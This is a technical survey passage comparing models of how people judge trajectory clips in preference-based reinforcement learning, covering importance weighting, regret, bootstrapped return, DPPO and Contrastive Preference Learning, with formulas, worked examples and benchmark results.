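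Whether the weights belong in the policy's reward depends on what they represent. If people overlook parts of a clip because their attention is limited, the weights reflect a flaw in the labelling. Discarding them is then right, because the agent pursues what people would have wanted if they had noticed every step. If people really care more about a stumble than its reward of −2 implies, discarding the weights loses part of what they want. Early and colleagues raise this question in a footnote. An agent that maximises rewards that include the viewer's bias might concentrate on one impressive moment and a good ending, and neglect the rest. They leave the choice to others but argue that the reward model must represent the bias either way. A model that weights all steps equally and ignores history can fit the biased preferences only by distorting the rewards.

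History is a problem at this stage too, because Preference Transformer's rewards depend on the past 100 steps but the policy chooses actions from the current state alone. Early and colleagues avoid this problem by giving the agent the hidden state. When Kim and colleagues tried something similar, adding the previous predicted reward to the state, the average score fell from 49.4 to 37.8 in the mazes and from 83.7 to 76.9 in locomotion. They suspect the reinforcement learning algorithm caused the drop, because its designers had tuned its settings for Markovian problems.

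Taranovic and colleagues measured how much is lost by fitting values to whole segments and then using them one step at a time. They fitted per-step values with an equal-weight sum, then trained some policies on each step's own value and others on the segment's total, assigned to every step in the segment. With 500 comparisons, the totals led to 78% success, compared with 67% or 63% for the individual values, depending on the type of network. The individual values also became much less useful as segments grew from 1 step to about 16.

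This result supports the complaint that per-step values are unreliable, but the remedy is to stop dividing credit among steps. That suited the data because each segment came from one of four policies of differing skill, so its steps tended to be similarly good or bad. Taranovic and colleagues acknowledge that finer weights would work better where a segment mixes good and bad actions, and they propose learning such weights in future work.

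### Importance from a model of the environment

Verma and Metcalf (2024), in *Hindsight Priors for Reward Learning from Human Preferences*, build each step's importance into its reward, so that importance affects the policy. Their method, Hindsight PRIOR, uses a transformer world model that predicts the next state from the steps so far. The model's attention weights measure how much each earlier step contributes to the prediction, and the method uses them as estimates $\alpha_t$ of each step's importance.

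For each labelled clip, they add up the rewards that the reward model currently predicts, then divide the total $\hat G$ among the steps in proportion to importance:

$$r^{\text{target}}_t = \alpha_t\, \hat G$$

An extra term in the loss penalises the squared difference between each predicted reward and its target. Suppose the predicted rewards are 0.2, 0.5 and 0.3, and the importance estimates are 0.1, 0.8 and 0.1. The total reward is 1.0, so the targets are also 0.1, 0.8 and 0.1. Changing the predicted rewards to match these targets leaves the total and the predicted preference unchanged. The extra term selects one of the many ways to divide the total that fit the label equally well. Verma and Metcalf keep the unweighted formula and use the world model's attention weights only to set the targets, although *Reward Models in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025), a survey, describes their method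 as putting those weights into Kim and colleagues' formula.

Multiplying a clip's total by each step's importance has a weakness. Importance is never negative, so all the targets in a clip have the same sign as its total. If a clip of three strides and a stumble totals 1, and the stumble has an importance of 0.7, the stumble's target is 0.7, a large positive reward for a mistake. The ordinary preference loss has to correct this with evidence from other clips.

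Verma and Metcalf tested the method online and measured performance relative to an agent trained on the benchmark reward. On six Meta-World tasks, Hindsight PRIOR averaged 0.66, compared with a mean of 0.55 for four earlier methods. On three tasks from the DeepMind Control suite, a set of simulated movement tasks, it reached 0.59 against 0.51. They describe these gains as recovering 20% and 15% more reward. Dividing the total evenly across steps did about as well as PEBBLE, the earlier method they built on, so the choice of steps mattered. Preferences were also necessary, because the agent learned nothing when the extra term dominated the loss.

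Verma and Metcalf assume that the steps that best predict the future are also the ones people notice when they judge a clip. They cite research on selective attention in support, but they did not test the assumption on people, and they list it among the method's limitations. Their labels came from a scripted teacher, so the improvement can't have come from matching a viewer's attention. A likelier explanation is that steps with a large effect on what follows, such as grasping an object, are often where the benchmark reward changes. Importance would then help predict rewards even if the labeller weights every step equally.

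### Weights from a demonstration and reasons from people

Gao, Shi and colleagues take their weights from a recording of an expert performing the task. For each step in a labelled clip, they find the most similar step in the recording and measure the distance $d_t$ between the two. The weights are

$$w_t = \frac{\exp(-d_t/\tau)}{\sum_{t'} \exp(-d_{t'}/\tau)}$$

so steps that resemble the expert's count for more. The constant $\tau$ controls how uneven the weights are, and they approach equality as it grows. The weights are fixed before the reward model is fitted, and the rewards are Markovian. This removes the trade-off between weight and reward that complicates Preference Transformer, and it tests unequal weights without the influence of history.

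With one demonstration and 200 labels per task, the method succeeded 69% of the time across the eight Meta-World tasks, compared with 42% for equal weights. Success declined as $\tau$ increased from 0.7. The demonstration provides extra information, but other ways of combining it with the same labels averaged 45% at best. Using the weights to set reward targets, as Verma and Metcalf do, gave 37% success on the sweeping task, compared with 75% for the weighted sum. The researchers attribute the difference to a conflict between the extra loss term and the preference loss.

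This is the clearest evidence that unequal weights can improve a policy, even though they aren't used once the rewards have been learned. It is weaker evidence about human judgment. The method from Gao, Shi and colleagues gives little weight to a fall because it looks nothing like an expert's performance, whereas Preference Transformer gave a lot of weight to a flip. The two methods can't both be describing what viewers notice. Gao, Shi and colleagues also ran a small test with 200 human labels on each of two tasks. Their method succeeded 56% and 70% of the time, compared with 19% and 39% for Preference Transformer, but they did not report results for the equal-weight model.

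A more direct approach is to ask people what influenced them. Nayak, Shaik and colleagues (2026), in *Reason-guided Human Reward Modeling for Preference-based Reinforcement Learning*, collected 350 comparisons of a simulated off-road robot. Labellers chose the better path and ticked reasons such as "safe clearance" or "smoothness". The reward model learns to predict both the choice and the reasons. The reasons identify which qualities mattered but not which moments, and the model predicts the reasons from an average over the whole clip. Nayak and colleagues also penalise sudden changes in reward from one step to the next, which conflicts with the idea that a few moments are decisive. Adding the learned reward to the task's own reward raised the success rate from 67.5% to 77.5%, but that comparison doesn't separate the effect of the reasons from that of the rest of the human feedback.

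### Rewards that depend on what comes next

Gao, Fang and colleagues argue that people judge an action partly by how it turns out. In their example, a risky action leads to a good state 10% of the time and a bad state 90% of the time, while a safe action always leads to a neutral state. The labelled clips happen to show the risky action leading to the good state three times and the bad state twice. A model that weights all steps equally gives the risky action part of the credit for the good state, so it may rate the risky action above the safe one.

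Their method, Hindsight Preference Learning, makes the reward for a step depend on the steps that follow it. A neural network first learns to compress the next several steps into a short code $z$, using the large dataset that has no labels. The reward model then learns a reward $\hat r(s, a, z)$ for an action given its outcome, and an unweighted sum of these rewards predicts the preference. Before training the policy, the researchers average over the outcomes that could have followed:

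$$\hat r(s, a) = \mathbb{E}_{z \mid s, a}\big[\hat r(s, a, z)\big]$$

If the gamble is worth 1 when it succeeds and −1 when it fails, its average value is 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × (−1) = −0.8, so a safe action worth 0 is better. Averaging also gives a principled way to turn judgments that depend on context into rewards for single steps, which Preference Transformer lacks.

Gao, Fang and colleagues fitted both models to the gamble 500 times. The equal-weight model overrated the risky action in almost half of the runs, while Hindsight Preference Learning consistently favoured the safe one. Both models predicted every label correctly. The labels followed the sum of the benchmark rewards, so a model can credit the wrong step even when the equal-weight assumption is true. The researchers concede that an agent might still learn to avoid the gamble, because the reward for the bad state also counts against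 gambling.

On Kim and colleagues' four locomotion datasets, Hindsight Preference Learning averaged 90.0, compared with 80.6 for Preference Transformer and 77.7 for the equal-weight model in the same set of experiments. The difference was larger on a task where a robotic hand manipulates a pen, also with human labels. There, the three scored 70.9, 11.2 and 14.1, respectively. Importance weights don't explain these gains, because Hindsight Preference Learning counts every step equally. Some of the gains may come from the unlabelled data, which the other two reward models don't use during fitting.

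## The view that people judge decisions and prospects

Importance weights and history-dependent rewards are both based on what happens inside a clip. Knox and colleagues argue that people also consider what the agent could have done instead and how well placed it is when the clip ends. They illustrate this with two pairs of clips.

In one pair of clips, an agent in a grid loses a point for every step until it reaches a goal. One clip shows it taking two steps towards the goal, and the other shows two steps away. Both clips total −2, so the standard formula predicts that people have no preference. Weighting the steps by importance doesn't change this, because any weighted average of −1 and −1 is −1. Knox and colleagues suspect that most people would still choose the clip in which the agent gets closer.

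The other pair shows a car moving fast near a brick wall. The first clip ends just before the car hits the wall, so its total reward is 0. In the second, the car is about to crash but escapes with a scrape, which gives it a negative reward. The first clip therefore has the higher total, even though the car in it is about to crash. Changing the weights on the rewards can at best produce a tie, by ignoring the scrape. The same problem arises in any task where the important reward comes at the end, such as chess or football.

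### How to calculate regret

Knox and colleagues propose that people judge a clip by its regret, which measures how far its decisions fall short of the best available. They define regret using the optimal value of a state, $V^*(s)$, which is the return an agent can expect if it acts optimally from that state on, and $Q^*(s,a)$, which is the return it can expect if it takes action $a$ first and acts optimally afterwards.

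If every action has a certain outcome, the regret of one step is the optimal value before the step, minus the reward for the step and the optimal value after it:

$$\text{regret}_t = V^*(s_t) - \big[r_t + V^*(s_{t+1})\big]$$

Adding this up over a clip of $k$ steps makes most of the values disappear. The value of each state in the middle appears twice, once with a minus sign as the end of one step and once with a plus sign as the start of the next. Only the values of the first and last states remain:

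$$\text{regret}(\sigma) = V^*(s_0) - \Big(\sum_{t=0}^{k-1} r_t + V^*(s_k)\Big)$$

If the agent in the grid starts five steps from the goal, the optimal value is −5. Moving two steps towards the goal earns a reward of −2 and leaves the agent three steps away, so the regret is −5 − (−2 − 3) = 0. Moving two steps away from the goal also earns −2 but leaves the agent seven steps away, so the regret is −5 − (−2 − 7) = 4. For the car, suppose a crash has a reward of −50 and a scrape has a reward of −5. The car that drives from safety into an unavoidable crash has a regret of 0 − (0 − 50) = 50. If a scrape was the best outcome still possible for the other car, its regret is −5 − (−5 + 0) = 0.

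Chance complicates this. Suppose a lottery ticket costs 2 points and has a 1% chance of paying 100, so buying one loses 1 point on average. Someone who buys a ticket and wins gains 98 points, and the formula above gives a regret of −98, as if the purchase were better than optimal. Knox and colleagues remove the effect of luck by replacing the actual outcome with the expected one:

$$\text{regret}(\sigma) = \sum_{t=0}^{k-1} \big[V^*(s_t) - Q^*(s_t, a_t)\big] = -\sum_{t=0}^{k-1} A^*(s_t, a_t)$$

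Here $A^* = Q^* - V^*$ is the optimal advantage, which is zero for an optimal action and negative for any other. Under this definition, buying the ticket has a regret of 1 whether or not it wins. The two definitions agree when outcomes are certain.

The probability that a person prefers the first clip is then

$$P(\sigma^1 \succ \sigma^2) = \operatorname{logistic}\big(\text{regret}(\sigma^2) - \text{regret}(\sigma^1)\big)$$

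where $\operatorname{logistic}(x) = 1/(1+e^{-x})$. The clip with less regret is more likely to win. In the grid, where the regrets are 0 and 4, people choose the clip that approaches the goal with probability 0.98. (Assmus and colleagues print this formula with the sign reversed, which would mean that people prefer the worse decisions.)

Because regret is the negated sum of the advantages, this is the standard formula with $A^*$ in place of the reward, and every step still counts equally. A standard reward model fitted to such judgments would therefore learn advantages as if they were rewards.

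### Why regret reveals the best policies

Knox and colleagues also ask what a learner could recover if people followed a preference model perfectly and compared every possible pair of clips, of some fixed length, without limit. They call the model identifiable if any reward function that fits these preferences best has the same optimal policies as the reward that produced them. The reward values themselves may differ. They prove that regret is identifiable and that partial return, in general, is not. The proof for regret has four steps:

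1. The fitted reward function reproduces all the preference probabilities, so it ranks the clips by regret in the same order as the true reward function.
2. No clip has a regret below zero, and only clips made up entirely of optimal actions have a regret of exactly zero. These clips therefore share the top of the ranking.
3. Every optimal action appears in at least one of these clips, so together they show which actions are optimal in each state.
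4. A policy is optimal if it takes only such actions. The two reward functions agree on those actions, so they have the same optimal policies.

The proof relies only on the ranking, so it holds whether people choose with some randomness or always pick the clip with less regret. But it assumes that people perceive regret accurately and that the learner can calculate it exactly.

The researchers used 100 randomly generated grids to test the effect of limited data, with a program supplying the labels. Each preference model learned from labels that followed its own formula. With 30 labels, the regret model led to a near-optimal policy in 83 grids and the partial return model in 73. With 3,000 labels, the figures were 96 and 91. When the researchers swapped the labels, the regret model did worse on partial return labels than the partial return model did on regret labels, so wrongly assuming that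 people judge by regret may be the worse mistake.

Regret is also harder to compute. The optimal values depend on the reward function, which changes throughout training, so an exact calculation would mean solving the whole task again after every update. Knox and colleagues approximated these values instead. For their main task, they took 70 policies and calculated in advance how much of each reward feature, such as coins or roadblocks, each policy would collect from every state. They could then compute each policy's value under any candidate reward, and they used roughly the best of these as the optimal value. The method was slower than fitting partial return, and its loss rose and fell sharply during training. Contrastive Preference Learning, a later method, avoids the calculation by learning a policy directly from the regret formula.

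### The delivery study

To find out which formula describes people better, Knox and colleagues taught a driving game to workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks. A delivery van moves around a 10-by-10 grid. Each move subtracts 1 point, or 2 on a brick road. Coins add a point and roadblocks subtract one. Reaching the destination adds 50 points and hitting a sheep subtracts 50, and either ends the game. The researchers described the points as dollars and let participants drive the van on practice maps.

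Each participant then compared 40 to 50 pairs of three-step clips. The researchers excluded people who did poorly on a comprehension test or who ever preferred hitting a sheep to avoiding one. This left 1,812 preferences from 50 of the original 143 people.

The researchers designed the game so that bad driving is easy to recognise but the best route is hard to work out from most squares. Participants therefore couldn't judge regret perfectly, which makes the test harder for the regret model. But the researchers also deliberately chose many pairs of clips on which the two models disagree, so the gap between them might be smaller on randomly chosen pairs.

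| Preference model | Weight on value of first state | Weight on sum of rewards | Weight on value of last state | Cross-entropy loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guessing | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.69 |
| Partial return | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.62 |
| Regret | −1 | 1 | 1 | 0.57 |
| Weights fitted to the preferences | −0.53 | 1 | 0.94 | 0.55 |

The researchers calculated the losses on preferences they had not used to fit the models. Regret predicts people's choices better than partial return, but neither predicts them well. The regret model's loss of 0.57 is roughly what a model would get by always giving the person's actual choice a probability of 0.56. The equivalent probability is 0.54 for partial return and 0.50 for guessing.

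A more direct test holds the difference in partial return constant. Knox and colleagues looked at pairs in which the first clip earned exactly 1 point less than the second, and separately at pairs in which it earned 2 points less. In both groups, the more a clip improved the van's position relative to the other clip, the more likely people were to choose it. The correlation was at least 0.3. Partial return can't explain this, because the difference in partial return is the same for every pair in a group.

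According to the fitted weights in the last row of the table, people gave the van's final position almost as much weight as the rewards in the clip, but they gave its starting position only about half as much. This puts them between judging decisions and judging prospects. Someone judging decisions gives the starting position full weight, so a van that began in a good position gets no credit for it. Someone judging prospects ignores the starting position and considers how much the van has earned and how much more it can earn.

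Knox and colleagues then split the human preferences into equal batches, learned rewards from each batch separately, and trained policies on those rewards. With batches of about 180 preferences or more, both models always produced near-optimal policies, although the regret model usually scored slightly higher. With batches of about 90 or fewer, the regret model produced near-optimal policies more often.

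Partial return did this well only because the researchers collected extra data to help it. With the 1,437 first-round preferences alone, it scored −12.7 on a scale where 0 is a random policy and 1 is an optimal one, while regret scored 0.999. The first-round clips couldn't show whether an additional step was good or bad in itself, so the researchers added clips in which the game ended early.

### How far the result generalises

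The researchers know what each square is worth and teach this to the participants, so they can calculate the partial return and regret of every clip instead of inferring them from the choices they want to explain. But this makes the setting unusual. People who compare clips of a robot doing a backflip are not told what each movement is worth, and many would struggle to say what the best next movement was. The study's participants had also just practised driving the van, which may have encouraged them to think about the decisions.

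Another limitation is that no action in the delivery game had a random outcome. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues, 2025) points out that regret is then equivalent to the change in expected return, which is the reward earned in the clip plus the improvement in the optimal value of the agent's state. The two differ when chance is involved. In the paper's example, a van that enters a tunnel comes out of another one chosen at random, and one of the exits has a sheep on it. The change in expected return depends on where the van comes out, while regret depends on whether entering the tunnel was a good decision. The delivery study therefore shows that people consider more than the rewards in a clip, but it can't show whether they would still judge a good decision favorably if it turned out badly.

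People's judgments also depend on what researchers show, teach and ask them. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues tried three ways of steering people towards a chosen preference model: showing them each clip's partial return or regret, training them to judge by one of these, and changing only the wording of the question. The first two brought people's choices close to whichever model the researchers chose. The new wording had a significant effect only for some models in some settings. When people had to apply their training to a different task, their choices did not match one of the models, possibly because the procedure was tiring. If people can learn to judge by either quantity, there may be no single formula that describes their choices under all instructions.

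### When people misunderstand the environment

To judge regret, a person must know what the best decision would have been. Marklund and Van Roy (2024), in *Choice Between Partial Trajectories*, show how a person's mistaken belief about the environment can lead a learner to the wrong goal. In their example, an agent should reach a treasure quickly and loses one point per step. In one clip, it loses 1 point and reaches the left edge of a grid. In the other, it loses 2 points but gets closer to the treasure. A person who wrongly believes that the grid wraps around, so that an agent leaving on the left reappears on the right, prefers the clip that goes to the edge. A learner that knows the true layout, and assumes that the person knows it too, can explain this choice only by inferring a large reward on the left.

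Marklund and Van Roy propose judging a clip by its bootstrapped return, which is the sum of its rewards plus the person's own estimate of the rewards to come:

$$\sum_{t=0}^{k-1} r(s_t, a_t) + V(s_k)$$

The estimate $V$ can be wrong. The learner fits $r$ and $V$ together, so the mistaken belief about the left edge ends up in $V$ and the reward for the treasure stays in $r$. Similarly, a chess player may prefer clips in which a side captures the opponent's queen, but only because capturing it usually leads to a win. The learner should put the value of the capture in $V$ and the reward for the win in $r$. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) uses the same formula to describe people's choices.

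Marklund and Van Roy prove that this separation works under two assumptions. One is that some reward function describes the person's preferences between complete futures. The other is that the person prefers one clip to another exactly when they prefer the future they imagine following it, and that they imagine the same agent and environment for every clip. Under these assumptions, if functions $r$ and $V$ together match all the person's choices, then $r$ correctly describes what the person wants, even if the imagined future is inaccurate.

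The model also covers people who add up only the rewards inside a clip, since $V$ can be zero. But assuming partial return or regret generally gives the wrong reward when people judge by bootstrapped return. The guarantee requires preferences between clips of every length, and most datasets contain clips of only one length.

Marklund and Van Roy note that the reward models in Christiano and colleagues' experiments, which used the standard method, sometimes gave reward for events that were only a sign of reward to come. This is some evidence that people think ahead, because raters who considered only what had already happened would not have trained the models to reward such events.

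### When the agent will not act optimally

Even a person who understands the environment perfectly may not expect the agent to make the best decisions after the clip ends. *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues, including Knox, 2025) gives the example of a car that can take a short road along the edge of a cliff or a longer road well away from it. The cliff road is better for a perfect driver, so choosing it has no regret. If people prefer it for that reason but the trained agent drives slightly clumsily, the car may go over the edge.

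Dandekar and colleagues keep the regret formula but replace the optimal advantage with $A^{\pi_{\text{belief}}}$, the advantage under the policy that the person imagines the agent will follow. They argue that people should ideally imagine the best policy that training on their labels could produce. They also prove that if imagining the wrong policy makes the person misjudge the value of an action by $\delta$, the trained policy's expected return falls by at most $\delta/(1-\gamma)$. When the discount factor $\gamma$ is 0.99, this bound is $100\delta$, so the guarantee is weak for long tasks. The proof assumes one-step clips, labels without noise and an agent that obeys every label.

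They then tested the idea in a small grid with cliffs. The agent took random actions some of the time, and a program labelled the clips, assuming either the correct amount of randomness or a different one. An agent that never acted randomly did best when the labels assumed optimal behaviour, with an average return of 7.9, compared with 3.5 when they assumed it acted randomly half the time. An agent that did act randomly half the time did better when the labels assumed the correct amount of randomness (−7.4) than when they assumed optimal behaviour (−8.5). But when the agent acted randomly 10% of the time, labels that assumed optimal behaviour still worked better than labels that assumed the correct amount of randomness. In this test, assuming optimal behaviour was harmful only when the agent was quite unreliable, and even then the difference was small.

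Dandekar and colleagues also ran an experiment on people, using videos of a car in a driving simulator. First, one group watched the car drive well, another watched it drift across lanes and crash, and a third saw no video. All participants then compared 15 pairs of clips of legal driving, with one clip in each pair faster and the other more cautious. The final analysis included 46 people per group and used only answers given with very high confidence. Those who had seen the crashes chose the cautious clip more often than those who had seen good driving (p = 0.015). The effect was small, and neither group differed significantly from the people who saw no video.

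The optimal advantage of a clip doesn't depend on what a person watched beforehand, so Knox and colleagues' formula can't explain this difference. The crash video may have lowered participants' opinion of the car's ability, as their written comments suggest. But it may also have made accidents more vivid and led participants to care more about safety, which would be a change in the reward rather than in their beliefs about the car.

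### The future of the policy on screen

Assmus and colleagues, in their August 2026 paper, agree that people may not know the optimal policy. Their alternative is that people extrapolate from what they see. A viewer who watches an agent for a while can form an idea of how that agent will carry on, without knowing how an ideal agent would behave. In their model, the score of a clip with $L$ steps is

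$$\sum_{k=1}^{L-1} \gamma^{k-1} r(s_k, a_k) + \gamma^{L-1}\, \hat Q(s_L, a_L)$$

and the difference between two scores goes into the usual logistic formula. The sum covers every step except the last. $\hat Q(s_L, a_L)$ is the viewer's estimate of the return from the last step onwards if the policy on screen continues. Assmus and colleagues allow this estimate to be wrong by up to a fixed amount, in either direction. Because the discount factor multiplies the estimate, the error matters less in longer clips. With $\gamma = 0.99$, the estimate counts at 96% of its size in a clip of 5 steps and at 61% in a clip of 50.

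Assmus and colleagues place their model between partial return and regret. Like bootstrapped return, it includes the value expected after a clip ends but leaves out the value of the first state. This omission matters when two clips start in different places. Suppose each step has a reward of −1. In one clip, an agent starts two steps from its goal and moves two steps farther away. In another, an agent starts ten steps away and moves two steps closer. If the policy usually heads straight for the goal, and discounting is ignored, the scores are −2 − 4 = −6 and −2 − 8 = −10. Their model therefore predicts that people prefer the first clip, with probability 0.98. Regret is 4 for the first clip and 0 for the second, so the regret model predicts the opposite preference with the same probability.

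People in the delivery study gave the starting position about half weight, so their preferences don't clearly support either prediction. For this pair of clips, the weights fitted to those preferences give a probability of only 0.54 that a person prefers the agent that moved closer to the goal.

In their robot experiments, Assmus and colleagues tested their learning algorithm, SP3O, on preferences that a program calculated from the benchmark reward. The program used the rewards from the rest of the recorded run as the estimate of the future. These labels fit the model by design, and Assmus and colleagues did not test the model on people.

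### Regret for the policy that made the clip

Cho, Ju and colleagues (2025), in *Policy-labeled Preference Learning*, also bring in the policy that produced the clip, but they keep the comparison with optimal behaviour. They define the negative regret of a step as

$$Q^{\pi}(s_t, a_t) - V^{*}(s_t)$$

where $\pi$ is the policy that produced the clip. Knox and colleagues have $Q^*$ in place of $Q^\pi$, so they assume that the agent acts optimally after each step. A clumsy driver who turns onto the cliff road has no regret by their definition, because a perfect driver would do the same. By Cho and colleagues' definition the regret is large, because this driver will probably go over the edge.

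Cho and colleagues argue that ignoring which policy produced a clip can mislead a learner. Suppose a skilled policy does best by going through one state and a weak policy does best by going through another. Preferences between clips from the two policies then seem to contradict each other. A learner that assumes both policies are optimal has to attribute the contradiction to randomness in the environment, so it learns the environment's dynamics incorrectly. Their method avoids this by labeling each clip with the policy that produced it.

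They tested the method on six Meta-World robot-arm tasks, with a program labelling the clips by their estimated regret. When the clips came from a mixture of policies that succeeded 20% and 50% of the time, the method's average success rate was 57%. Contrastive Preference Learning, which uses the optimal advantage, averaged 34%. A two-step method with an ordinary reward model averaged 52%, even though the labels followed regret. So a method with a more accurate preference model can still do worse than the standard pipeline, because the rest of the algorithm also affects performance.

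The method requires a record of which policy produced each clip, which datasets often lack. For such cases, Cho and colleagues assumed that each clip came from a policy that would always take exactly the actions shown. This reduced performance slightly when the clips came from similar policies and substantially when they came from a mix of policies.

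## The view that the reward model should be dropped

Importance weights, regret and bootstrapped return are all attempts at a better formula for how people's choices depend on rewards. An and colleagues argue that an agent can learn without such a formula. Labels show which clip a person preferred, so a network can learn to predict preferences by ordinary supervised learning. Recovering per-step rewards from the same labels requires an extra assumption, and they took their plot of predicted against true rewards as a sign that the recovered rewards are often wrong. Their method, Direct Preference-based Policy Optimization (DPPO), trains a policy on predicted preferences without calculating rewards.

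### From predicted preferences to a policy

DPPO starts with a preference predictor that An and colleagues adapted from Preference Transformer. Preference Transformer reduces each step to a reward and adds up the weighted rewards. DPPO's predictor instead keeps a vector for each step and combines the vectors into one score for the whole clip. That score can depend on the steps in any way, so the predictor could fit the preferences of a person who notices only stumbles as well as those of a person who averages everything.

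With only 100 or 500 labels per task, the predictor can easily overfit. An and colleagues found that its predictions could vary greatly between two clips that a person could hardly tell apart. They therefore added a smoothness term to the cross-entropy loss:

$$\nu\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\big(\hat P(\sigma \succ \sigma') - 0.5\big)^2\Big]$$

Here $\sigma'$ comes from the same recording as $\sigma$ but starts slightly earlier or later, and $\nu$ sets the strength of the penalty. If two clips share 80 of their 100 steps and the predictor gives a probability of 0.9 that one is preferred, the penalty is $0.16\nu$. The penalty is zero when the predicted probability is one half.

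The predictor then labels pairs of clips from the large unlabelled dataset, and the policy learns to act more like the preferred clip than like the rejected one. To measure how far a policy $\pi$ is from a clip, DPPO compares the policy's action in each recorded state with the recorded action and averages the distances:

$$d(\pi,\sigma) = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{t=0}^{k-1} \mathbb{E}_{\tilde a \sim \pi(\cdot\mid s_t)}\big[\lVert \tilde a - a_t \rVert\big]$$

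For a preferred clip $\sigma^+$ and a rejected clip $\sigma^-$, the policy's score is

$$\log \frac{\exp(-d(\pi,\sigma^+))}{\exp(-d(\pi,\sigma^+)) + \exp(-\lambda\, d(\pi,\sigma^-))}$$

and training maximises the average score. If $\lambda$ is 1, only the difference between the two distances matters. A policy at distances of 0.2 and 0.6 scores −0.51, and so does a policy at 1.2 and 1.6, which resembles neither clip. Lowering $\lambda$ to 0.5 changes these scores to −0.64 and −0.91, so the policy now loses by drifting away from recorded behaviour. If $\lambda$ were 0, the rejected clip would have no effect and DPPO would simply imitate the preferred clips.

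### Equal weighting in the distance

DPPO averages over steps when it measures the distance between a policy and a clip, even though it doesn't assume that people judge a clip by its average reward. The policies in An and colleagues' experiments choose a single action in each state, so every action in a preferred clip pulls the policy towards it with the same force, and every action in a rejected clip pushes the policy away with the same force, which is weaker than the pull. If a person rejects a clip of three strides and a stumble because of the stumble, DPPO pushes the policy away from the strides as hard as from the stumble.

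Varied comparisons can correct much of this, as they can for a reward model. If strides are equally common in preferred and rejected clips, the pull toward preferred clips outweighs the push away from rejected ones because $\lambda$ is below 1, and the policy keeps striding. Stumbles occur mostly in rejected clips, so the policy learns to avoid them. The method no longer assumes that people weight every step equally when they judge a clip, but it still divides credit equally among the actions. An and colleagues' definition of the distance allows other ways of combining the steps, but they chose the mean.

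### How much of the gain comes from dropping the reward

An and colleagues compared DPPO with Preference Transformer on the same human labels. Kim and colleagues had collected some of these labels, and An and colleagues made the rest. They turned rewards into policies with two standard offline algorithms, implicit Q-learning (IQL) and conservative Q-learning (CQL), which learn the value of actions from recorded data. In the table, a random policy scores 0 and an expert scores 100.

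| Method | Locomotion (6 datasets) | Pen: a robotic hand manipulates a pen (2) | Kitchen: a robot arm does several chores in order (2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPPO | 78.8 | 75.7 | 51.0 |
| Preference Transformer with IQL | 67.8 | 48.0 | 44.1 |
| Preference Transformer with CQL | 62.2 | 25.0 | 13.2 |
| Benchmark reward with IQL | 82.7 | 52.6 | 54.7 |
| Benchmark reward with CQL | 85.1 | 43.3 | 11.8 |

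DPPO beats Preference Transformer on all three groups of tasks, but the pen results suggest that the learned reward was not the main problem. Giving IQL the benchmark reward raised its score by only 5 points, while DPPO was 28 points ahead of Preference Transformer. Much of DPPO's advantage must therefore come from how it trains the policy. An and colleagues suspect that algorithms that learn action values perform poorly with the simulated hand used in the pen tasks, whose actions have 24 dimensions. A method with a reward model can also score well. Hindsight Preference Learning, by Gao, Fang and colleagues, scored 70.9 on a pen task in separate experiments.

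The Kitchen results also depend heavily on the policy algorithm. With Preference Transformer's reward model, CQL scored 13.2 and IQL 44.1, while imitating the best tenth of the recordings scored 47.2. When An and colleagues added their smoothness term to Preference Transformer, its score with IQL rose to 49.4. DPPO is less than 2 points ahead of that on Kitchen, but still 24 points ahead on the pen tasks.

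DPPO's advantage on locomotion depends on An and colleagues' rerun of Preference Transformer. On hopper-medium-replay, a dataset of a one-legged robot, DPPO scored 73.2 and Preference Transformer scored 59.7 in the rerun. Kim and colleagues had reported 84.5 for Preference Transformer, and *Contrastive Preference Learning* (Hejna, Rafailov and colleagues, 2023) lists 78.9. Across the four locomotion datasets that Kim and colleagues also used, DPPO averages 85. Preference Transformer averages 70 in the rerun but 84 in Kim and colleagues' paper, which would leave almost no difference. The rerun used fewer labels on one of the four datasets, 100 instead of 500. DPPO was also more consistent. On hopper-medium-replay, its standard deviation across five runs was 5 points, compared with 26 for Preference Transformer.

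An and colleagues left out the mazes, where Preference Transformer had its largest advantage over equal-weight models, because they found a bug in the test environment. The goal moves from episode to episode in the recordings but stays in the same place during testing. When they made it move during testing too, IQL's scores with benchmark rewards fell from over 60 to under 2 in the medium-sized mazes. This weakens the maze results as evidence for any method.

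DPPO also had the highest average when the other comparisons were repeated with a scripted teacher, which weights every step equally. Its advantage therefore doesn't depend on people paying more attention to some steps than others.

### Writing the preference formula in terms of the policy

Hejna and colleagues keep a formula for people's choices but remove the reward from it. They accept that people judge clips by regret, and they use a form of reinforcement learning that rewards the agent for keeping its actions varied as well as for doing the task. In this setting, the optimal advantage and the optimal policy determine each other:

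$$A^*(s,a) = \alpha \log \pi^*(a \mid s)$$

where $\alpha$ sets the importance of variety. Putting the right-hand side into the regret formula gives

$$P(\sigma^+ \succ \sigma^-) = \operatorname{logistic}\Big(\alpha\sum_t \gamma^t \log \pi(a^+_t \mid s^+_t) - \alpha\sum_t \gamma^t \log \pi(a^-_t \mid s^-_t)\Big)$$

The only unknown is now the policy, so ordinary supervised learning can fit it to the labels. Suppose the policy gives each good action a probability of 0.8 and each bad one 0.2. With $\alpha = 1$ and no discounting, it predicts that people prefer a clip of two good actions to a clip of one good and one bad 80% of the time. If people choose the first clip more often than that, training raises the probability of the good action further.

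Hejna and colleagues prove that this method, Contrastive Preference Learning (CPL), finds the optimal policy given unlimited labels based on regret. Because a policy's probabilities add up to 1, its implied advantages are guaranteed to be the optimal advantages for some reward function. A network that learned advantages without this constraint would have no such guarantee. With limited data, many policies can fit the labels equally well, including some that favour unrecorded actions, so Hejna and colleagues borrow $\lambda$ from An and colleagues to keep the policy close to the recordings.

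In Hejna and colleagues' main tests, a program labelled clips of robot-arm tasks by estimated regret, so the labels fit the regret formula by design. When each clip appeared in only one comparison, CPL beat a reward model combined with IQL on five of six tasks. When the policy learned from images, CPL trained in 10 hours instead of 16.5 and used less than a quarter as many parameters. On the human labels from Kim and colleagues' four locomotion datasets, CPL averaged 85, compared with 88 for Preference Transformer. Most of the shortfall came from one dataset, on which CPL scored 48 and Preference Transformer 77. Hejna and colleagues think that dataset's labels may not follow regret, because a single person made them using rules planned in advance.

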